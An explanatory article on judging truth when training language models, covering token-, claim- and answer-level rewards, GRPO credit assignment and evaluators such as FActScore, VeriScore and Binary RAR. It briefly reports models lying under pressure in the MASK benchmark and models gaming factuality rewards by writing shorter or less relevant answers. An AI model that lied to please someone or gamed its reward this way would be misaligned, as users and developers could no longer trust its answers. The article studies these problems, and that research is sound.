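# Token-level and response-level judgments of truth in training language models

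## What can be true or false: a token, a claim or a whole answer?

Some of the text that large language models write is false. Developers try to reduce these falsehoods by scoring text a model has produced and then adjusting the model to make high-scoring text more likely. A response-level judgment gives a whole answer one verdict. A token-level judgment marks individual tokens (words or word fragments) as right or wrong, and judgments of claims and sentences fall in between. Choosing among these levels is awkward because a model generates one token at a time, but a token can't be true or false until it combines with others to form a claim.

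Suppose that a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910.

Only the last date is wrong. The Nobel Prize website's page *Marie Curie* gives 1911 for the chemistry prize and confirms the rest. Counting each word or number as one token, the answer is 26 tokens long and the error sits in the 26th. (Real systems may cut "1910" into smaller pieces, which would put the error in the last piece.)

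### How a model writes, and how training changes it

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, which the RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* writes as

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A developer can therefore make a false answer rarer only by changing the probabilities of tokens, whether they judge tokens, claims or whole answers.

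Pretraining, the first stage of training, sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a huge collection of text. The model learns what people tend to write, which is only partly true. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) showed that a model would make errors even if its training text contained none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, they expect the model to invent at least a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

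Reinforcement learning comes later and works on text that the model itself has just written. In its vocabulary the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible next token a probability. After the model has written an answer, a person, another model or a program assigns a *reward*, a number that training tries to increase. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces the main family of algorithms to one line, which in simpler notation reads:

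$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; w_t \times \nabla_\theta \log p_t.$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token it picked at step t, given the text so far. The right-hand factor is the direction to shift the weights to make that token more likely after the same text. The number $w_t$ sets the size of the shift. A positive $w_t$ makes the token more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If $w_t$ is zero, there is no shift.

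In most current methods $w_t$ is an *advantage*, which measures how much better the output did than some baseline. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. It subtracts this average from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers the Curie question four times, with "1911" in two answers and "1910" in the other two, and a checker assigns a reward of 1 to an answer without errors and 0 otherwise. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the false ones get −1.

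GRPO then gives that number to every token in the answer. All 26 tokens of a false answer get −1, including "Warsaw" and "1867". The +1 on correct answers offsets this penalty if they contain the same words in the same places, but it may not if they are worded differently. The −1 on "1910" also doesn't teach the model the right date. Because probabilities must sum to one, other tokens gain whatever probability "1910" loses, but the penalty doesn't favor "1911" over "1912". The model has to learn that from the answers that got the date right.

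A model trained to maximize reward can drift into strange text that satisfies the checker. Developers often guard against this with a *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Training then maximizes the reward minus β times the divergence between the current model and a frozen copy of the starting model. Suppose the starting model split its probability evenly between "1910" and "1911" and training has moved it to 10 and 90 percent. The divergence at that position is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, set β to 0.001 for the larger of their two models, so the penalty for this correction is less than 0.0004, against a reward of 0 or 1. A penalty that small does little to stop the model from learning a date. They use the penalty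 to preserve correct answers that the starting model already gave. Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models now turn the penalty off.

### Why "1910" has no truth value of its own

Philosophers have long disagreed about what kinds of things can be true or false. The candidates include beliefs, sentences, utterances and propositions (what sentences in different languages can have in common). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) finds that each of the usual candidates makes a meaningful claim about what the world is like. The logician Alfred Tarski explained how a sentence's truth depends on its parts. A name such as "snow" refers to something but isn't itself true or false. A predicate applies to some things and not to others. A sentence that combines the two is true if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.

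By that standard "1910" refers to a year and asserts nothing. It gets a verdict only from the claim it completes, and the same token can complete a true one: by the Nobel website's account, Curie produced radium as a pure metal in 1910. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* does list "sentence-tokens" among the possible truth-bearers, but that means particular written or spoken sentences, which have nothing to do with a language model's tokens.)

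Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) build this point into their method in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. They split "The city of Riga is in Latvia" into a first part, "The city of Riga is in", which can carry no signal of truth, and a second part, "Latvia", where the statement becomes true or false. The words "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" in the Curie answer are like the first part of the Riga sentence. They belong to a false claim, but a true ending was still possible after them.

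This gives a reason for treating the date as the error, though the reason is partly a matter of convention, since keeping "1910" and changing the event to the isolation of radium would also repair the claim. The date stands out because a model writes from left to right. When it reached the 26th token, the other 25 were fixed, and "1911" would still have made the answer correct. An error in the middle of a sentence is harder to attribute to one token, because later words could still make the sentence true.

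Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that language models produce falsehoods because they write one token at a time. Their proof doesn't use next-word prediction, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time. So the way a model generates text doesn't settle whether to judge its tokens, its claims or the whole answer.

### The unit judged and the unit credited

The Curie answer gets a different label at each level.

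| Unit judged | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | False |
| Atomic claim | Born in Warsaw: true. Born in 1867: true. Shared the physics prize in 1903: true. Won the chemistry prize in 1910: false |
| Token | "1910" wrong, the other 25 free of error |

An atomic claim is a short statement of one piece of information that a checker can verify by itself. Dividing an answer into such claims is a separate problem. The three verdicts are consistent about the facts but preserve different amounts of detail, since "false" would also describe a biography in which every detail was invented.

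Besides choosing what to judge, a developer must decide which tokens the judgment will affect in training, which researchers call credit assignment. The unit judged and the unit credited can be the same, as in Chen, Asai and colleagues' method. A second model compares the entire answer with documents retrieved from the web and returns 0 if it finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. GRPO then applies that score to the entire answer.

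They can also differ, which is easy to miss when a paper emphasizes claim-level checking. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2025) extract the claims from an answer, verify each against search results, and combine the counts into one number. Its first term is F/(T+1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims; further terms reward detail and relevance. The Curie answer has three supported claims out of four, so it scores 3/5 on the first term. With the date corrected, it would score 4/5. The checker identifies the false claim, but the combined number doesn't record which claim it was, so every token receives the same advantage, whether it belongs to a true claim or the false one.

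The same thing happens outside factual questions. *AnchorCredit* (2026) describes a model that must predict an object's weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. When the weight and dimensions are wrong, the shared advantage turns negative, so training penalizes the correct folding prediction along with the errors.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also begins with claims but then applies the verdicts to individual tokens. In its example, the statement that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024" is false, and the method penalizes only "11.4%". Tokens in supported claims get a small positive advantage, and the remaining tokens get zero. If the method can't isolate the error reliably, it penalizes the whole claim. Applied to the Curie answer, this would make "1910" less likely, make the 17 tokens of the true claims slightly more likely, and give zero advantage to the eight tokens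 from "and" to the last "in".

A fourth arrangement judges the whole answer but still credits tokens separately. PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO, trains an additional model to predict the final reward from any point in the text. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the change in that prediction. If 60 percent of the continuations from "won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in" would end in a correct answer, the expected reward there is 0.6. It falls to 0 after "1910", so the date gets −0.6. "Warsaw", which barely changed the expected reward, gets roughly 0. The expected reward has to be estimated, however. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes a variant called VinePPO that drops the additional model and instead averages the rewards of several continuations sampled from a given point, though this requires generating much more text. *Each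 Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes another way to credit tokens separately. Its method replays a finished answer with and without the information that the checker used, and places the credit mainly where the model's predictions differ most. When a database query named a nonexistent table, "telefone", that word received much of the penalty.

How much this matters depends on how localized errors are. Li and colleagues found that, when an 8-billion-parameter model answered financial questions, hallucinated tokens made up 2.77 percent of an answer on average, with a median of 1.87 percent. One wrong token in 26 is 3.8 percent, so the Curie answer is, if anything, slightly worse than typical. Yet 94.7 percent of groups of eight sampled answers contained at least one answer with a hallucination. For material like this, whole answers will often be judged "false" even though most of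 their tokens contain no error. The share of hallucinated tokens could be quite different in biographies or essays, which may not resemble financial answers full of figures from a supplied document.

### Truth, support and honesty

So far, "true" has meant that a claim agrees with the facts. But checkers have access only to documents, and methods differ in how they use them. *Faithfulness* is agreement with a document supplied to the model, which Li and colleagues reward. If a user supplied a brochure that misprinted the date of the chemistry prize as 1910 instead of 1911, the answer "1910" would be faithful but false. Researchers make a similar distinction when they call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the prompt and *extrinsic* if it conflicts with the training data or the outside world.

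Methods also differ in how they treat claims that the documents neither support nor contradict. Li and colleagues count a claim as hallucinated if the document contradicts it or doesn't support it. The checker of Chen, Asai and colleagues flags only contradictions. If no retrieved page covers Curie's school days, an invented detail about them would therefore count as hallucinated under the first method but not be flagged under the second.

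Honesty differs from truth because it depends on whether a model's statements match its beliefs. Whether language models have beliefs in the human sense is disputed, so *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition of a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing pressures it to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is then a statement that departs from that belief, made so that someone will accept it. A model that always answers "1910" when asked neutrally, and writes "1910" in the biography, is honest but wrong. If it instead answers "1911" when asked neutrally but writes "1910" because a press officer wants the text to match the brochure, it has an accurate belief and is lying.

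Across 27 models available by early 2025, Ren and colleagues also found that accuracy rose steeply with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). None of the leading models they compared was explicitly honest in more than 46 percent of cases. These results are a reason to be careful about what training for truth achieves. The factuality rewards described above all compare text with documents, not with what the same model would say under neutral questioning, so they penalize "1910" equally whether the model was mistaken or lying.

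The word *representation* is also ambiguous in this literature. Sometimes it means the form that a judgment of truth takes in training. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses "sentence-level and token-level representations" in this sense when discussing how finely to divide a reward. Elsewhere it means the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes for each token, in which researchers look for a signal of truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn against assuming that the labels and the signal match. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model whose training data never included the name Bissau may have no internal signal either way. They put such statements in a third class, neither true nor false. A developer can also train on one label per answer even when the signal inside the model appears at a single token, and finding a signal there doesn't show that token labels would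 be better training data.

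## How is a long answer turned into a truth score?

The Curie answer is short enough for a person to list its four claims and look each one up. Developers who score thousands of answers need a program for this, and most of the programs they use follow the same five steps:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims, such as "She won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910".
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense by itself. Here "She" becomes "Marie Curie".
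3. Search the web, or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia, for passages that bear on the claim.
4. Ask a language model whether the passages support the claim.
5. Combine the verdicts into one number.

Choices at every step can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that later evaluators adapted. They wanted a unit smaller than the sentence because ChatGPT, as of early 2023, packed 4.4 pieces of information into an average sentence, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A checker that judges sentences must either call all of those false or add a label for partial support, on which raters tend to disagree. Min and colleagues instead score an answer by its factual precision, the share of its claims that a chosen source supports:

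$$P = \frac{S}{T}$$

Here S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The Curie answer gets 3/4, or 0.75. A model's FActScore is the average of P over the prompts it answers.

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, which is why the original experiments used them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

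A model can raise its precision by saying less. If it deleted its second sentence about Curie, its score would rise from 0.75 to 1. It can also raise its average by declining to answer, since refusals aren't counted.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, narrowed the loophole by also rewarding the number of supported claims. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FactReasoner*, write its measure as

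$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K},$$

with F1@K set to 0 if no claim has support. K is the number of supported claims that earns full marks for recall. With K = 8, the Curie answer has a recall of 3/8, or 0.375, and an F1@K of 0.5. The shortened answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.4 and the deletion no longer pays.

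Recall is normally the share of relevant items that were found, but nobody has a list of everything worth saying about Curie, so this measure uses a target count, K, instead. With K set to eight, any eight supported claims earn full recall, whether or not they mention radium. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds a list of reference facts from source material, weights them by importance, and measures how many the answer covers.

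SAFE also replaced Wikipedia with Google Search and added a step that resolves pronouns and vague references. FActScore had no such step, so one of its claims about the actor Lanny Flaherty began "His notable film credits".

Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) objected in *VERISCORE* that both methods try to check everything. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" as a claim and split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details of time and place needed to identify it, and skips opinions, advice and fiction. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns while splitting the sentence into claims. Three raters who compared the two sets of claims chose VeriScore's in 93 percent of 360 judgments.

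*Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore as its main metric, with GPT-5 extracting and checking the claims. The definition of F1@K has changed between papers, however. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims that models produce in a given domain, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is lower. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) counts unsupported claims as well as supported ones toward recall, which would raise the Curie answer's score from 0.5 to 0.6.

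Even under a single definition, K depends on which models an evaluator includes. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that changing the pool of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical answers. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### How finely to split

The Curie answer could also be split into fewer or more than four claims. VeriScore's definition would probably keep the place and year of birth in one claim, while a stricter reading of "one piece of information" would separate each prize from its date.

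| How the evaluator splits the Curie answer | Supported claims | Precision | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace and birth year together | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Birthplace and birth year apart | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Each prize apart from its date as well | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The finest split scores highest because "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry" is counted as a separate true claim, and only the claim about the date is false. Recalculating K with the same splitter would reduce the difference in F1 but not the difference in precision.

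Real evaluators differ about as much in how many claims they extract. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several splitting methods on the same biographies, and the averages ranged from 20.2 to 32.9 claims per biography, as cited in *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024). The FActScores changed along with the counts. The gap can widen on less formulaic text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) ran three evaluators on 200 long answers about subjects such as psychology and virology. One extracted 5,198 claims, and VeriScore extracted 10,686.

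Clearer instructions haven't settled how to split an answer into claims. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, require an atomic claim to be indivisible, faithful to the original meaning, verifiable and independent of context. These requirements conflict, because a claim needs extra detail to stand alone, and that detail makes it divisible again. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, revised their guidelines for splitting German administrative documents several times, but people and models still disagreed about conditions and about sentences joined by "and". In their poster, they illustrate the difficulty of counting facts with the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall".

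The splitters rarely misstate what an answer says. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the original and 13 that a reader couldn't understand out of context. Most of the variation therefore comes from counting the same information in different ways. This needn't hurt a comparison that uses one splitter for every model's answers, but it does add noise. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them.

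### What a claim loses when it stands alone

Suppose a model's biography of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, says that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" produces a complete sentence, but a search may find evidence about someone else with that name. The evaluator would then accept a false claim about the footballer. Gunjal and Durrett use this case to argue that a claim needs enough context to identify who and what it is about.

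One test of adding context to atomic claims used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and was based on the right person's article. Accuracy was 68.7 percent for claims without added context and between 73.4 and 76.2 percent for three methods of adding it.

Adding context to a true claim can also lead the evaluator to reject it. "The album was released in 2018" might become "The 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but never mentions that the album is a compilation, the evaluator rejects the whole claim, including the date. In a test with artificial evidence, Gunjal and Durrett found that between 1.7 and 9.6 percent of rewritten claims had this problem. At those rates, a biography with 30 claims could easily contain one or two.

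Liu and colleagues try to keep a claim's context without letting an error in that context make the whole claim false. TriQua stores a core fact, such as (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry), and attaches the date as a qualifier. The checker receives both together and marks which part is wrong. Each part counts separately in the score, so the Curie answer gets 5/6. On 157 biographies, with Qwen3.5 as the checker, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.090 for VeriScore. Scoring each TriQua claim as a whole raised the error to 0.092. However, some of TriQua's advantage arises because the human scores also count small facts one by one.

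Splitting may not help with short claims when the evidence is already available. In the same study, a model that judged each claim as a whole did better overall than any of the three methods that split it first.

### Evidence and verdicts

An unsupported claim may still be true. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with Google results, the results supported 55 percent of the claims and contradicted only 2.8 percent. For the remaining 42 percent, the results were inconclusive, often because no snippet connected the parts of the claim. They later saw the same problem in claims that VeriScore had rejected. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, but no search result mentioned both the era and stuffed tigers. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so a low score may be due as much to a poor search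 as to a poor answer.

The score also depends on the source used to check the answer. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points for models that answered at length, and their ranking changed.

Sources can also contradict each other, which FActScore assumes away. FactReasoner handles this with probabilities. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each retrieved passage with 0.99. A language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts the claim. Take the claim that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1910, and give it the numbers from Marinescu and colleagues' own example: a misprinted brochure supports the claim with strength 0.8, and an encyclopedia contradicts it with strength 0.9. If both passages were certain to be reliable, the weight for "true"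 would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the weight for "false" 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The claim's probability would be

$$\frac{0.08}{0.08 + 0.18} \approx 0.31.$$

Allowing for a 1 percent chance that each passage is wrong raises the claim's probability to 0.32, so the evaluator rejects the claim. In the example, a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59, and the evaluator accepts the claim.

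On 157 biographies with human labels, FactReasoner's precision estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.16 for FActScore's prompt and 0.27 for VeriScore's, both run with the same Llama model. Most of the gain seems to come from comparing each claim with every passage retrieved for the whole answer. This cut the error to 0.11, from 0.23 for a version of FactReasoner that compared each claim only with the passages retrieved for it. Modeling conflicts between passages as well didn't reduce the error further, since most related passages agreed with each other. Comparing every claim with every passage can require 31 × 93 = 2,883 comparisons for a biography with 31 claims and three passages per claim, while an ordinary evaluator makes 31.

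These verdicts don't measure whether a claim was worth making. If the Curie answer added that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, its precision would rise to 4/5. Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more varied questions. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) criticizes treating an answer as a flat list of separate checks, which ignores order and grouping. True claims can also mislead when read together.

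### Agreement with people, cost and delay

People who check claims by hand agree fairly well, at least on biographies. In the FActScore study, pairs of raters gave the same label to between 88 and 96 percent of claims, depending on which model generated them. The best automatic versions of this check gave each model a score within two percentage points of the human score.

That figure describes averages over many biographies and doesn't show errors on single claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller Llama model combined with a second test, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, so its totals were too high. The Llama method's mistakes fell in both directions and largely canceled out. This is fine for ranking models but less reassuring for training, where each answer gets its own reward and its errors have little chance to cancel.

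A more recent audit by Amatya and colleagues tested VeriScore on single claims. Two of the authors labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84 percent of the claims, while they agreed with each other on only 78 percent. Where the two agreed, they confirmed 97 percent of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65 percent of its rejections. A model trained on these verdicts would seldom be rewarded for an unsupported claim but would often be penalized for a supported one.

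Checking one biography by hand cost about $4 in 2023. Using commercial models for VeriScore in 2024 cost $1,038 for 400 answers, or about $2.60 each, and Song and colleagues trained smaller open models to avoid that expense. Checking is also slow. Rajendhran and colleagues counted an average of 14 sentences and 23 claims per answer, so VeriScore makes 14 model calls to split an answer into claims, 23 searches, and 23 model calls to judge the claims. Together these take about 100 seconds. Scoring eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts one after another during training would take more than 220 hours.

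VeriFastScore replaces the separate calls with one. It runs a search for each sentence of the answer, then gives the answer and all the results to an 8-billion-parameter model that lists and judges the claims in a single pass. This is 6.6 times faster. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.94 across models but at 0.80 for individual answers, so the faster method loses some of the accuracy that training needs. Another evaluator, FaStFact, extracts claims from larger chunks of text and skips the search when the model is already confident of the verdict, according to *ElementCheck* (2026).

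### The lost link to the tokens

An evaluator can compute 3/4 without recording where in the answer each claim came from, and so can a developer who uses VeriScore as a reward for the whole answer. But to make only "1910" less likely, a developer has to trace the rejected claim back to the 26th token, and the rewriting in steps 1 and 2 makes this harder.

Even the simple claims about Curie don't map directly onto the text. "Marie Curie was born in 1867" uses the first four tokens of the answer, skips "in Warsaw", and continues with "in 1867". Those first four tokens also belong to the claim about her birthplace. If the model had got the year wrong, they would be part of one true claim and one false one, and the verdicts alone wouldn't determine whether to reward or penalize them. The claim about the chemistry prize starts with "Marie Curie", but the answer has only "She", which appears several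 words earlier and is attached to a different verb.

Searching the answer for the exact words of a claim often fails too. When Rajendhran and colleagues compared the claims VeriFastScore and VeriScore produced for the same answers, 71.6 percent matched in content and verdict, but only 23.7 percent matched under an exact comparison. Two programs that find the same information usually phrase it differently, and neither has to use the answer's wording. Gunjal and Durrett tested three methods for adding context to claims. The methods changed between 73 and 99.5 percent of claims, and two of them increased the average length from 7.6 words to about 15. If the checker then rejects a claim because of an added phrase, as with the compilation album, a developer could penalize correct words in the answer.

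Some evaluators recover part of the link between extracted facts and the answer's text. TriQua's checker copies out the part of a claim that is wrong, and a text search finds which fact in TriQua's own list contains it. Finding the error in the answer would take a further search. Schmidt and colleagues propose projecting extracted facts back onto the original text, though mainly so that people can spot gaps and disagreements.

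Dates and names are easy cases because rewriting usually leaves them intact. Song and colleagues give a harder example, the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a great martial artist. Evidence could confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that the victory strengthened the reputation. The link between them would then be in doubt, and a splitter may drop it or express it in words that don't appear in the answer.

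## What happens to the tokens when a whole answer gets one verdict?

Many developers give the whole answer one number and never trace a rejected claim back to its tokens. The penalty for "1910" in the Curie answer therefore also applies to the 25 tokens that contain no error. How much harm this does depends on what happens over thousands of sampled answers and on what developers reward.

### One number for every token

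Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the reward r(y) of each possible answer y, weighted by the probability that the model writes it:

$$J = \sum_y P(y)\, r(y).$$

Changing the model's weights θ changes only P(y). The gradient of P(y) equals P(y) times the gradient of log P(y), so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y P(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log P(y).$$

No program can sum over every possible answer, so it samples a few and averages. P(y) is a product of token probabilities, which makes its logarithm a sum, and each sampled answer contributes

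$$r(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log p_t.$$

The reward r(y) is outside the sum over tokens, so it multiplies every token's gradient by the same amount. GRPO replaces r(y) with the advantage, which is also outside the sum. Li, Guo and colleagues split the sum into hallucinated tokens and faithful ones. A negative advantage lowers the probability of both groups, and because there are far more faithful tokens, they can account for most of the update.

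Suppose the model answers the Curie question four times and the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Every token in a false answer gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58, and every token in the correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73.

If the four answers differ only in the last date, only the dates end up with a net reward or penalty. "Warsaw" gets −0.58 three times and +1.73 once, which adds up to zero, while "1910" gets a total of −1.73 and "1911" gets +1.73. But if the correct answer begins "Born in Warsaw in 1867, Marie Curie", its +1.73 goes to "Warsaw" after different text. In the original wording, "Warsaw" then gets only the three penalties, which total −1.73, the same as for the wrong date.

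The exact weights depend on the version of the algorithm. Standard GRPO also divides by the length of the answer, so each token in a false 260-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a false 26-token answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the length or the standard deviation. With this variant, the weights in the example would be −0.25 and +0.75.

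### Does a true token get its credit back?

One group of four answers is a poor guide to what training does in the long run. Averaged over many samples, and apart from a scaling factor, the weight on a token approaches

$$Q(s, a) - V(s),$$

where s is the text so far, a is the token, V(s) is the expected reward just before the token and Q(s, a) is the expected reward just after it. PPO approximates the same difference from its additional model's predictions of V(s).

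Suppose the model writes "Warsaw" in 90 percent of its answers and "Paris" in the rest. A quarter of the "Warsaw" answers are free of errors, and none of the "Paris" answers are. The expected reward before the model names the city is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, so "Warsaw" averages 0.025 above it and "Paris" 0.225 below. The true token gets a slightly positive signal on average, even though training penalizes three-quarters of the answers that contain it.

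So a response-level reward doesn't teach the model that Curie was born somewhere else. Its main drawback is noise. When one answer in four is correct, a token that has no effect on the verdict, such as "was", gets a weight of −0.58 three times out of four and +1.73 the fourth time. These weights average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. "1910" gets −0.58 every time. In a single answer, then, the useful push on the date is smaller than the typical random push on each neutral token around it. The random pushes average out slowly, with the typical size of their average falling to 0.1 after 100 independent samples and 0.01 after 10,000.

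Li, Guo and colleagues prove that response-level credit is noisier than their own token-level credit when four times the mean squared number of hallucinated tokens is less than the length of the answer. The proof assumes that all tokens have equally noisy gradients whose average correlation isn't negative. The Curie answer has one hallucinated token among 26, so it easily meets the condition (4 < 26). But longer answers usually contain more hallucinated tokens. At the average rate of 2.77 percent in their financial data, the condition fails once answers exceed about 325 tokens. Token-level credit may still be less noisy beyond that length, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

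Long answers cause another problem. When every answer in a group gets the same verdict, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. If a model gets each claim right 90 percent of the time, independently, an answer with 30 claims has no errors only 4 percent of the time. About 70 percent of groups of eight answers would then contain no correct answer.

Even when a group contains a correct answer, GRPO penalizes each false answer less as false answers become more common in the group. A single false answer among eight gets an advantage of −2.65, but if seven of the eight are false, each gets −0.38. In the financial data, 76.6 percent of hallucinations came from groups in which at least five of the eight answers contained a hallucination.

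More samples would reduce all of this noise, but they can't correct a reward that favors the wrong behavior. Under an all-or-nothing verdict, adding a sentence that is true 90 percent of the time lowers the chance of a perfect score by a tenth. The token that opens the sentence therefore gets negative credit on average, even though the sentence is usually true, and the model can raise its expected reward by saying less.

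### Binary RAR: any contradiction scores zero

Chen, Asai and colleagues published the best-known test of an all-or-nothing verdict in October 2025. They call their reward Binary RAR (binary retrieval-augmented reward). The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Before training, they stored up to ten web pages for each prompt, found by searching for the answer already in the dataset. During training, the model writes eight answers to each prompt. A search program picks the eight stored passages most relevant to each answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the answer. The reward is 0 if Qwen3-32B finds a contradiction and 1 if it doesn't. Binary RAR runs two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward because it doesn't split the answer into claims.

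The table compares Binary RAR with several other ways of training Qwen3-8B. The first three columns give the percentage of claims that a separate checker found unsupported. WildHallucinations is a set of questions about real people, places and topics, many of them obscure. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers over a reference model's, with a correction for length.

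| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B as released) | 76.2 | 47.6 | 61.9 | 54.7 |
| Preference pairs ranked by VeriScore | 66.9 | 39.8 | 53.4 | 53.0 |
| RL, general quality rating as reward | 80.4 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 55.0 |
| RL, VeriScore precision as reward | 51.7 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 42.2 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 45.8 | 29.2 | 37.5 | 53.9 |

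Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward removed a similar share of hallucinations, and most of the difference came from biographies. They differed much more in answer quality. The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, although it trained for only 1,000 steps, about half as many as the Binary RAR model. The gap in hallucinations was wider on the smaller Qwen3-4B, where the rate fell from 66.2 percent to 37.7 percent with Binary RAR and to 46.9 percent with VeriScore.

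In the biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. The nearly constant number of correct claims suggests that penalizing every token in a false answer didn't destroy true content, which fits the argument that true tokens get their credit back over many samples.

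This result depended on the KL penalty, however. In one experiment with β at 0.001, the model learned to collect the reward by writing very short answers, and its AlpacaEval score dropped. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this. The experiment seems to have used the 4B model, since the main results use 0.001 for the 8B model. If so, the right setting differs between two models of the same family, and a developer would have to search for it each time.

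Chen, Asai and colleagues attribute their results to judging the answer as a whole and giving no partial credit. They tried three alternatives, and each lowered AlpacaEval scores:

- They turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward by giving 1 to answers that scored above 0.5. The reward was still sensitive to style.
- They rewarded the share of claims that the documents didn't contradict. The model learned to write true statements that were less relevant.
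- They had the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10. The model learned the styles that the verifier preferred.

These comparisons support their explanation but don't fully rule out other explanations. For example, a cutoff of 0.5 accepts an answer in which 40 percent of the claims are false, so it is a much looser test than "no contradiction".

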